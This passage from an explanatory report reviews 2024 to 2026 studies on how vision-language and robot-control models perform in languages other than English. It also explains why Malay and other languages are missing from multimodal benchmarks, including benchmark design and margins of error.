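Manea and colleagues argue that the preference goes beyond this, and Gemma 3 is good evidence for their view. It has the strongest preference for English and tends to reject captions in Greek, Arabic and Ukrainian. Yet when both captions are in one of these languages, its accuracy is at most 4 points lower than in English. Qwen 3 VL shows almost no preference for any language.

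The preference for English mostly affects close decisions. When the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, models chose correctly about 95% of the time even with Azerbaijani, so they usually got the general meaning right. One of the pairs with the most errors in favour of English was about "a small bird" and "a tiny bird", a distinction that other languages may not make as clearly, while a pair about a teddy bear and a bird produced no such errors.

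### Where a Swahili caption goes wrong inside a model

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, looked inside two dual encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, to find where the loss occurs. They used 1,000 pictures with captions that people had written in each language. MetaCLIP-2 found the right match 78.1% of the time on average in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, but only 44.1% of the time in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. It scored 74.6% in Chinese, 69.4% in English and 22.1% in Swahili. (The captions are not translations of one another, so the English ones may simply be less specific than the Chinese ones.)

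An encoder splits a caption into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In MetaCLIP-2, 24 successive layers, called blocks, then update each token's numbers using information from the other tokens. The position at the end of the text collects a summary of the whole caption. After the last block, a final step converts this summary into the form that the model compares with pictures.

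One possible cause is that the finished summary encodes the caption's language, and that this moves Swahili captions away from the matching pictures. Han and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a caption's language from its summary more than 99% of the time. When they removed the information the classifier relied on, its accuracy fell below chance, but the average for the five weaker languages fell only from 44.1% to 43.0%. Removing the same amount of random information had about the same effect. Language information is therefore probably not the cause, at least in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

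Next, they ran MetaCLIP-2 on a Swahili caption and paused three blocks before the end. They replaced the Swahili caption's summary with the one from an English caption for the same picture, then ran the last three blocks as usual.

| Summary three blocks before the end | Correct matches in Swahili (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Swahili summary | 22.1 |
| From the English caption | 69.1 |
| From the French caption | 78.7 |
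| Average of the six stronger languages | 88.0 |

With the English summary, the Swahili score rose to the level of ordinary English captions. Summaries of unrelated English captions lowered the average for the five weaker languages to 7.7%, so the improvement came from the caption's meaning, not from the use of English.

This high score is expected, because the replacement is an almost finished summary of a good caption. It still shows that the last three blocks and the image side of the model work properly, and that the problem arises earlier. Replacing the summary after only four blocks barely helped, probably because the model still has to collect most of the caption's meaning from the Swahili words at that stage. The summary therefore seems to go wrong gradually, as it takes in information from words that the model represents poorly.

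Han and colleagues also retrained the first few blocks on translated captions, without new pictures. This raised Swahili from 22.1% to 42.1% on MetaCLIP-2 and Telugu from 5.2% to 31.9% on SigLIP-2. Translated text alone can therefore repair part of the loss, and it is easier to produce than new captioned pictures. The gap between the stronger and weaker languages shrank from 34 to 26 points on MetaCLIP-2 and from 42 to 30 on SigLIP-2.

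Languages with less training data tended to be further from English after the first blocks. Across ten languages, the correlation between the amount of training data and distance from English was −0.88 for MetaCLIP-2 and −0.64 for SigLIP-2. Han and colleagues don't claim that the lack of data caused this, because languages with less data also tend to have lower-quality text and longer token sequences.

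A low score doesn't always mean that a model is weak in a language. SigLIP-2 matched only 33.7% of the German captions, while MetaCLIP-2 matched 86.5% of them. But on the minimal pairs, the SigLIP-2 version that Han and colleagues used scored 70.5% in both German and English. Something about those particular German captions seems to lower SigLIP-2's score.

### PaMuk-Bench: what does fine-tuning repair?

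If missing data causes the gap, adding data should close it. *PAMUK-BENCH* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,200 short English texts, mostly photo captions, and their translations into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. It tested models before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of a particular task), with 6,080 training texts per language.

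The table shows three of the five tasks. Image generation scores estimate how much people would like the images. Caption scores measure overlap with a reference caption, and search scores, from 0 to 1, measure how high the relevant pictures rank.

| Task | Model | English, not fine-tuned | Other languages, not fine-tuned | Other languages, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
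| Generating images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 28.1 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| Generating images | Scale-RAE | 26.8 | 19.5 | 26.2 |
| Generating images | PixArt-Sigma | 29.7 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Writing captions | BLIP-2 | 12.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Writing captions | Centurio | 11.5 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Writing captions | LLaVA-1.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Writing captions | Pangea | 0.8 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Searching for images | CLIP | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.266 |
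| Searching for images | CLIP with a multilingual text encoder | 0.420 | 0.293 | 0.409 |
| Searching for images | BLIP-2 | 0.484 | 0.039 | 0.220 |

In the remaining two tasks, models predict how hard a text will be for an image generator or a search system. The gap on these tasks was small for some models, especially one that relies mostly on the pictures.

Gheorghe and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning always reduces the gap and can recover most of it. In image generation, fine-tuning closed 42% to 92% of the gap, depending on the model. In image search, it closed 91% for multilingual CLIP but only 41% for BLIP-2, which remained very weak in Arabic and Hindi.

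The captioning results show the problem with this comparison. After fine-tuning, LLaVA scored 14.2 in the other languages, almost seven times its English score, but it can't have become better at Danish and Hindi than at English. Before fine-tuning, it tended to write a whole paragraph about a picture, while the reference captions are single short sentences. Fine-tuning taught it to write short captions in the other languages, but it had no such training in English.

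To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune the English model as well. Let $Z$ be a score before fine-tuning and $F$ the score afterwards, with $L$ for the other language and $E$ for English. The reduction in the gap is

$$(F_L - Z_L) - (F_E - Z_E)$$

LLaVA gained 13 points in the other languages. If it also gained 13 in English, the gap would stay at 0.9 points. Gheorghe and colleagues didn't measure $F_E$, so the captioning results don't show whether the gap shrank. Pangea gained 14 points although it had no gap to close, so a gain in the other languages isn't enough to show that a gap shrank.

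The image-generation results are better evidence that the models lacked exposure to the language. For three of the four models, Gheorghe and colleagues used the original model's response to the English prompt as the training target for the translated prompt, so the models mainly learned to treat a Hindi prompt like its English equivalent. The original CLIP's Hindi score on image search rose from almost zero to 0.139, which also points to real learning because a search model has no reply format to learn.

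Still, about 6,000 short captions can't teach a model Hindi in general. The fine-tuned models probably learned the Hindi words for things common in these photographs, such as cats, trains and skateboards. Testing them on Hindi texts about other subjects would show how far the improvement extends.

### When a robot ignores the command

A model can produce a correct result without understanding the text. *Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that control a simulated robot using a camera picture and a written command. Chen and colleagues machine-translated the commands into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, and also ran each model with no command.

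In one group of tasks about moving objects, a model called OpenVLA-OFT lost only 2 points when the commands were in Chinese. But it lost only 1 point with no command, because the scene alone made the task clear. The small loss in Chinese therefore doesn't show that the model understood Chinese.

The clearest results come from a group of tasks called LIBERO-Goal. Almost the same scene appears in every task, so the robot needs the command to know whether to turn on the stove or open a drawer. OpenVLA-OFT lost 89 points in each of the four languages, exactly as much as with no command. These are the success rates of five other models, in per cent:

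| Model | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| ABot-M0 | 97.5 | 64.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-GR00T | 97.0 | 79.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | 97.5 | 95.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 96.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the vision-language model underlying each robot model. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 use models trained mainly on English data. ABot-M0 and the two Qwen models use versions of Qwen-VL, whose training included a lot of Chinese. All five robot models learned control mainly from English commands, so their ability to follow Chinese ones must have come from the underlying model.

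This doesn't explain why the Qwen3 version fails in Russian and Arabic. On the minimal pairs, Qwen 3 VL 8B scored within 5 points of its English result in both languages, so models of this family can handle both. Training on English commands may have preserved the connection between English and Chinese but not between English and the other languages. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in the robot model, where the representations of Chinese commands were close to those of English commands and the other languages were further away.

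The amount of web text doesn't explain the failure in Russian either, since Russian has more of it than any other non-English language in the table of minimal-pair results. Cosmos Policy, another exception, succeeded half the time with French commands but did no better with Chinese commands than with none, perhaps because its text encoder was trained on more French than Chinese.

The failures also depend on the robot task. In a different simulator, a Qwen2.5 model put a spoon on a towel 84.4% of the time with English commands, 83.3% with French ones and never without a command, so it was clearly using the French commands. But a version of the model trained for LIBERO-Goal mostly failed in French.

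Chen and colleagues raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 9.5% to 66% by replacing one to three nouns or verbs in the French commands with English ones.

They also trained a Qwen3-based model on data in all five languages and pushed its internal representations of the other languages towards the English ones. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate reached 77.5% in French, 80% in Russian and 92% in Arabic, with almost no loss in English. The main text describes the added data as translated questions about photographs, but the appendix mentions translations of the benchmarks' own commands. If the model trained on those, some of the gain came from training on test material, as may also have happened in PaMuk-Bench.

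### Have the gaps narrowed?

On the minimal pairs, the gaps narrowed considerably between two generations of Qwen's small open models. This table shows how many points each model lost relative to English:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Qwen 3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | 37.9 | 21.9 |
| Hindi | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Slovak | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Greek | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| Romanian | 14.3 | 4.5 |
| Czech | 12.8 | 6.9 |
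| Arabic | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Japanese | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| Vietnamese | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Ukrainian | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Italian | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Russian | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| German | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The average loss fell from 12.7 points to 5.5, while the English score rose by less than a point. Both models did worse with French instructions, but the average loss still fell by 7 points. Greek improved even though both models split Greek captions into more than four times as many tokens as English ones, so long token sequences evidently don't prevent a model from doing well in a language.

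This progress may not carry over to harder questions. On Swastik R's translated exam questions, Qwen3-VL-30B's score fell more in Hindi than Qwen2.5-VL-32B's, but scoring problems in that test make the comparison unreliable.

None of these four studies tested frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Other tests suggest the gaps are smaller for the strongest models, at least in widely used languages. In PM4Bench, GPT-5's scores varied much less between languages than Qwen3-VL-8B's, and GPT-6 Astra lost only a few points on charts with translated labels. But PM4Bench doesn't include Azerbaijani, Swahili or Telugu, so it can't show whether frontier models have closed the gap in the languages where smaller models lose most.

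## Why Malay and many other languages are missing from benchmarks

Of five large image benchmarks that cover many languages or Southeast Asian cultures, only two list Malay. This is partly because researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. In two of the five, most of the languages come from a single set of captions that includes Indonesian but not Malay. New Malay questions would require local speakers, local photographs and many hours of checking, and researchers have mostly spent that effort on other languages.

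### Which benchmarks include Malay

The five benchmarks got their questions in different ways. For *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), local people in 30 countries wrote questions in their own languages about pictures from their own countries. *All Languages Matter* (Vayani, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) covered 100 languages in ALM-bench by having GPT-4o write and translate most of the questions, which native speakers then corrected. *M5* (Schneider and Sitaram, 2024) and PangeaBench, from *Pangea* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2025), consist mainly of earlier datasets. *Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 Southeast Asian countries but is entirely in English.

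| Benchmark | Languages | Items | Origin of the text | Malay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 41 | About 237,000 | Six existing datasets and two small new ones by native speakers | No |
| CVQA | 31 | 10,374 | Local speakers, who also wrote an English version | Yes |
| ALM-bench | 100 | 22,763 | Mostly GPT-4o, in English; translated by GPT-4o and corrected by speakers | Yes |
| PangeaBench | 47 | About 361,000, two-thirds of them text-only | Twelve existing datasets and two new ones | Not listed, but probably present |
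| RICE-VL | 1 (English) | Over 28,000 | GPT-4 and trained annotators | No, but it has pictures from Malaysia |

PangeaBench does not list Malay among its 47 languages, but Yue and colleagues probably ran the Malay questions in its CVQA part. The list does include the code "my", which looks like Malaysia but stands for Burmese. (The code for Malay is "ms".) For CVQA, the list gives only nine languages but about 21,000 questions, which is the size of the whole of CVQA counted once in the local languages and once in English. Yue and colleagues also plot CVQA results for Tamil and Swahili, which are not among the nine.

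The absence of Malay from M5 is easier to trace to its source datasets. XM3600, a set of photographs with captions in 36 languages, supplies 36 of M5's 41 languages. PangeaBench uses 100 of the same photographs, whose captions supply 36 of its 47 languages. XM3600 has captions in Indonesian, Filipino, Thai and Vietnamese but not Malay. Both benchmarks also use xGQA, MaXM and MaRVL, none of which includes Malay. One team's choice of languages can therefore affect several later benchmarks.

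RICE-VL covers Malaysia but not Malay, because all its questions are in English. It therefore can't measure a language gap, but it does show large score differences between countries that share a language. Malay is an official language of both Malaysia and Brunei, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 0.78 on the questions about Malaysia and 0.58 on those about Brunei, and GPT-4o scored 0.77 and 0.55. The difference must come from what the models know about each country or from how hard the questions are. Scores on a good set of Malay questions about Malaysia would be a poor guide to how models do on Brunei.

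(These scores are not accuracy. Pranav and colleagues calculate them as

$$\frac{T + C + N/2}{3}$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer fits the question, $C$ is 1 if it shows cultural knowledge, and $N$ runs from 0 to 2 depending on whether the answer names the right country. A correct answer that doesn't mention a country gets at most 0.67.)

### What ALM-bench and CVQA found in 2024

These results are out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier, but ALM-bench is one of the few image benchmarks with scores for English, Chinese, Malay and Indonesian. The table shows the six models with the highest overall scores.

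| Model | English | Chinese (Simplified) | Chinese (Traditional) | Indonesian | Malay | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 85 | 78 | 85 | 85 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 79 | 53 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 80 | 77 | 69 | 62 | 68 | 16 |
| Qwen2-VL | 77 | 75 | 65 | 68 | 68 | 27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 24 |
| Molmo | 77 | 61 | 62 | 57 | 57 | 32 |

GPT-4o scored only 3 points lower in Malay than in English, while the open models scored 9 to 20 points lower. Every model scored at least 32 points lower in Amharic than in English.

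Small differences in this table mean little. Each score rests on about 230 questions, so the unpaired margin of error on a gap is roughly 6 to 9 points. Comparing languages also requires caution because most of the questions differ. Vayani and colleagues collected separate pictures for each culture, and only about 60 questions per language are translations of a shared set. GPT-4o (68) and Gemini (59) both did badly in Japanese, which has far more web text than Malay, so the Japanese questions may be harder. In one of them, GPT-4o replied that it didn't know who was shown in a portrait of the warlord Oda Nobunaga.

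GPT-4o also wrote most of the questions in this test, translated them, answered them and graded the answers. Vayani and colleagues regraded the multiple-choice and true-or-false answers in 20 languages with a Llama model and got almost the same scores, so the grading of those answers looks sound. That check doesn't cover the longer written answers, and it can't show whether GPT-4o has an advantage on questions it wrote.

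CVQA gives a cleaner comparison, because every question exists in both the local language and English. These are average accuracies over all the countries, in per cent:

| Model | English | Local language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6 | 35.5 | −14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 | −17.1 |
| mBLIP BLOOMZ | 39.3 | 32.7 | −6.6 |

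With more than 10,000 questions, the unpaired margin of error is about 1.2 points. GPT-4o's loss is within that margin, and Gemini's gain is slightly outside it. The average gap had therefore nearly disappeared for the two closed models by 2024, while some open models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on local-language questions. An average over 31 languages can still hide large losses in a few of them. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 60.7% in English to 51.2% in Portuguese on the Brazilian questions, and from 40.0% in English to 27.6% in Mongolian on the Mongolian ones.

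Romero and colleagues warn against comparing countries, because some teams wrote simple "what is this?" questions and others asked for deeper knowledge. Comparing the two versions of one country's questions avoids that problem.

### Speakers, hours and photographs

A native question needs at least two fluent speakers, one to write it and another to check it. CVQA had 76 contributors, with up to three for each combination of country and language. The organisers offered co-authorship to anyone who supplied at least 100 validated questions. This works well where researchers already know speakers who want a publication, but less well for a language whose speakers have few links to the field.

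ALM-bench covered 100 languages with just over 60 volunteers and an in-house team. It required native or bilingual speakers for most languages but accepted merely proficient speakers for some, including Igbo and Afrikaans. The volunteers and staff spent over 800 hours, or only about two minutes per question, which included checking the pictures. RICE-VL's annotators spent 720 hours, or about a minute and a half per question.

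Finding suitable pictures is another difficulty. Romero and colleagues preferred contributors' own photographs, since a model may have seen online pictures in training. This was easy for food, but people rarely have their own photographs of politicians or distant landmarks, so contributors also used openly licensed pictures from the web. ALM-bench's pictures came from licensed online sources, and native speakers rejected nearly 11% of those collected. Pictures of local industries were especially hard to find.

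Pictures from the web also tend to have little connection to the culture of people who speak the caption's language. To train their model, Yue and colleagues started with 10 million pictures from a multilingual web collection. A language model judged from the captions that about 60% had no tie to a particular country. After further filtering and failed downloads, about 1 million remained.

### Translation is weakest where reviewers are hardest to find

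Benchmark makers can use machine translation when they lack writers. Yue and colleagues call human annotation ideal but impractical for many languages, and they used GPT-4o to translate 300 MMMU questions into six languages. But a model that struggles to answer questions in a language is likely to translate badly into it too. GPT-4o translated ALM-bench's questions into Amharic, the language in which it then got its lowest score. Good reviewers matter most in such languages, but fewer are available.

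M5 ran into the same problem with translation into English. Native speakers wrote the questions for its two new datasets, and Schneider and Sitaram checked a fifth of them using Microsoft's Bing translator. One Hausa statement about drains came out as "All images are available on the exterior and exterior of the house". The supposed English translations of the two Berber examples printed in the paper aren't in English.

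GPT-4V also did far worse in Berber than in the other 11 languages on true-or-false questions about pairs of pictures. It scored 47% in Berber, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and between 79% and 94% in the others. The model may have learned no Berber, or may be unable to process its script, Tifinagh. Some of the questions may also be faulty, and a check that relied on this translator could easily have missed the errors.

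### Malay questions exist, but without pictures

There are plenty of exam questions in Malay. MalayMMLU, the text-only school test described earlier, has more questions than ALM-bench has across all 100 of its languages. Poh and colleagues collected and cleaned questions that were already online, so they didn't have to write any.

The discarded questions with pictures would be an obvious starting point for a Malay counterpart to MMMU. Researchers would need to check who owns the pictures, and diagrams copied from textbooks could be a problem, but they wouldn't need to write thousands of questions from scratch.

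Nobody has shown why Malay and many other languages are missing from benchmarks, though publication incentives probably play a part. Vayani and colleagues compare ALM-bench with 18 other benchmarks in a table that lists the number of languages in each, and they stress that ALM-bench has three times as many as CVQA. By that measure, a benchmark gains one language whether it adds 20,000 good Malay questions or 60 translated ones.

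Model developers also choose which languages to measure. Yue and colleagues built PangeaBench to evaluate their own model and made two new datasets for it: 400 conversations in eight languages about pictures, and the translated MMMU questions. Indonesian is the only Southeast Asian language in either dataset. A team that can cover only six or eight languages has an understandable reason to pick Indonesian, which has many more speakers than Malay in the narrow sense.

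### Can Indonesian stand in for Malay?

Readers interested in Malay must rely mostly on the Indonesian results listed in M5 and PangeaBench, though neither paper claims that Indonesian represents Malay. The ALM-bench scores suggest that a model's Indonesian score is a fair guide to its general ability in Malay. Four of the six models in the table above had Indonesian and Malay scores within a point of each other. Gemini scored 4 points higher in Indonesian and GLM 6 points higher in Malay, but both differences are within the margin of error.

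Indonesian is a less useful guide to local content. One Malay example in CVQA's guidelines pairs an image of an altar with a question about which spirit people worship there. The answer is Datuk Gong, a guardian spirit whom many Chinese Malaysians honour. An Indonesian team would be unlikely to write that question, and a model could perform very well in Indonesian and still answer it incorrectly.

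Indonesian scores also can't show mistakes specific to Malay, such as taking *pilih terus* in its Indonesian sense or spelling *Jumaat* as *Jumat*. A model that replied to every Malay question in Indonesian would do well on most multiple-choice tests, although Malaysian users would notice.

### A hundred languages can be structurally similar

Linguists call a set of languages typologically diverse if they differ a lot in structure, for example in word order or in how they form words. Covering many languages doesn't guarantee this. Of ALM-bench's 100 languages, 55 belong to the Indo-European family, which includes both Irish and Bengali. Among the 55 are Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand one another easily. In M5, 20 of the 41 languages are Indo-European.

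The mix of language families in a benchmark affects the averages that papers report. Suppose a model scores 80 in every Indo-European language and 60 in all the others. Its average over ALM-bench's languages is 71. Averaging first within each of the 15 families and then across families gives about 61. The drawback of the family average is that Japanese alone counts as much as all 55 Indo-European languages combined.

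Researchers who want structural variety can choose languages by their features instead. They take a database of features and calculate the share on which two languages differ. With $K$ features, the distance between languages $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of features on which } a \text{ and } b \text{ differ}}{K}$$

Here is a simplified example with four features:

| Feature | English | Malay | Indonesian | Chinese | Tamil |
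|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place of the object | After the verb | After the verb | After the verb | After the verb | Before the verb |
| Usual place of the adjective | Before the noun | After the noun | After the noun | Before the noun | Before the noun |
| Verb form marks past tense | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tone distinguishes words | No | No | No | Yes | No |

English and Malay differ on two of the four features, so their distance is 0.5. Malay and Tamil differ on three, so theirs is 0.75. The distance between Malay and Indonesian is zero.

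One common selection rule starts with a single language and repeatedly adds whichever language is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. If the first language is English, then Malay, Indonesian and Chinese are tied at a distance of 0.5. If researchers break the tie by choosing Chinese, the rule next adds either Malay or Indonesian, and then Tamil, which differs from English in word order. It adds whichever of Malay and Indonesian is left last, because that language brings no new structure.

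Sampling languages by structure would therefore help many neglected languages but not Malay, at least where Indonesian is already in the set. The reasons to include Malay are its speakers, its vocabulary and the culture of the places where people use it. Real databases have many more features than this example, and the extra features would separate Malay and Indonesian a little. But these databases also have many blanks for languages that linguists have described less fully.

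### "Chinese" is also several things

The label "Chinese" can hide differences too. ALM-bench splits it into Simplified and Traditional characters, and five of the six models in the table scored 6 to 10 points lower in Traditional. Models were probably trained on less text in Traditional characters, but the script may not be the cause, because the two sets have mostly different pictures and questions.

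This split is about writing and reflects little of how speech differs. Cantonese and Hokkien speakers generally can't follow spoken Mandarin, but they mostly read and write standard Chinese, which is based on Mandarin. A written test in standard Chinese can therefore miss a weakness that a speech test in Cantonese would expose. Vocabulary also varies by place. For example, 巴刹 is the Singaporean word for a market. ALM-bench treats Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi Arabic as separate languages, and the same approach would suit Chinese, particularly for speech.

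### Many languages or many questions

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more languages and more questions in each. If it can afford $B$ questions, divides them equally among $L$ languages, and expects a model to get a share $p$ of them right, the unpaired margin of error on the gap between two languages is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{B}}$$

If a benchmark divides 23,000 questions evenly among 100 languages and a model gets 70% right, the margin of error when comparing two languages is 8.4 points. With 10 languages, it is 2.6 points. The new M5 datasets have about 120 questions per language, so the margin is around 12 points at the same accuracy.

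A benchmark that covers many languages with fewer questions in each can still detect a large drop in scores. GPT-4o was so much worse in Amharic than in English that 2,000 questions weren't needed to show it, but nobody would have measured the gap without a test in Amharic. Translated questions also keep the content the same, so scores are comparable across languages if the translations are good. This design is probably better for a developer deciding which languages need work first.

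The strongest models' gaps between English and Malay are now small enough that a benchmark covering many languages is less useful for measuring them. A 3-point gap is within ALM-bench's margin of error, and translated questions about American street scenes would not test whether a model recognises the altar or understands the proverb about saving money. Questions written originally in Malay can test these things, but on their own they provide no English score for comparison.

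CVQA avoids much of this because contributors write each question in their own language and then translate it into English, so both versions keep the local content. But CVQA is small. Its contributors wrote an average of about 136 questions each. At that rate, around 15 people could write 2,000 Malay questions with English versions, enough to bring the unpaired margin below 3 points. A paired analysis could reduce it further.

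### Current efforts

OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark of Indian culture, in November 2025. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In India, 261 experts helped create it. OpenAI kept questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, so models score lower than they would on a random sample of questions. OpenAI advises against comparing scores between languages because the questions differ. It said it aimed to create similar benchmarks for other languages and regions.

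In Southeast Asia, researchers have concentrated on gathering material. Pranav and colleagues describe two such projects, SEACrowd and SEA-VL. SEACrowd collects existing text, speech and image datasets for nearly 1,000 of the region's languages, though its evaluation tasks cover only 36 of them. SEA-VL has gathered 1.28 million culturally relevant pictures from contributors, the web and image generators. The real photographs could ease the shortage of pictures for a Malay benchmark, but someone would still have to write the questions, because SEA-VL uses its collection for captioning and image search.

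Schneider and Sitaram plan to enlarge their two new datasets, which have no Malay. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that English questions may miss meanings that exist only in local languages, and suggest multilingual support for future benchmarks. Adding Malay to RICE-VL would take fairly little work, since it already has pictures and questions about Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore, and the questions need only careful translation.
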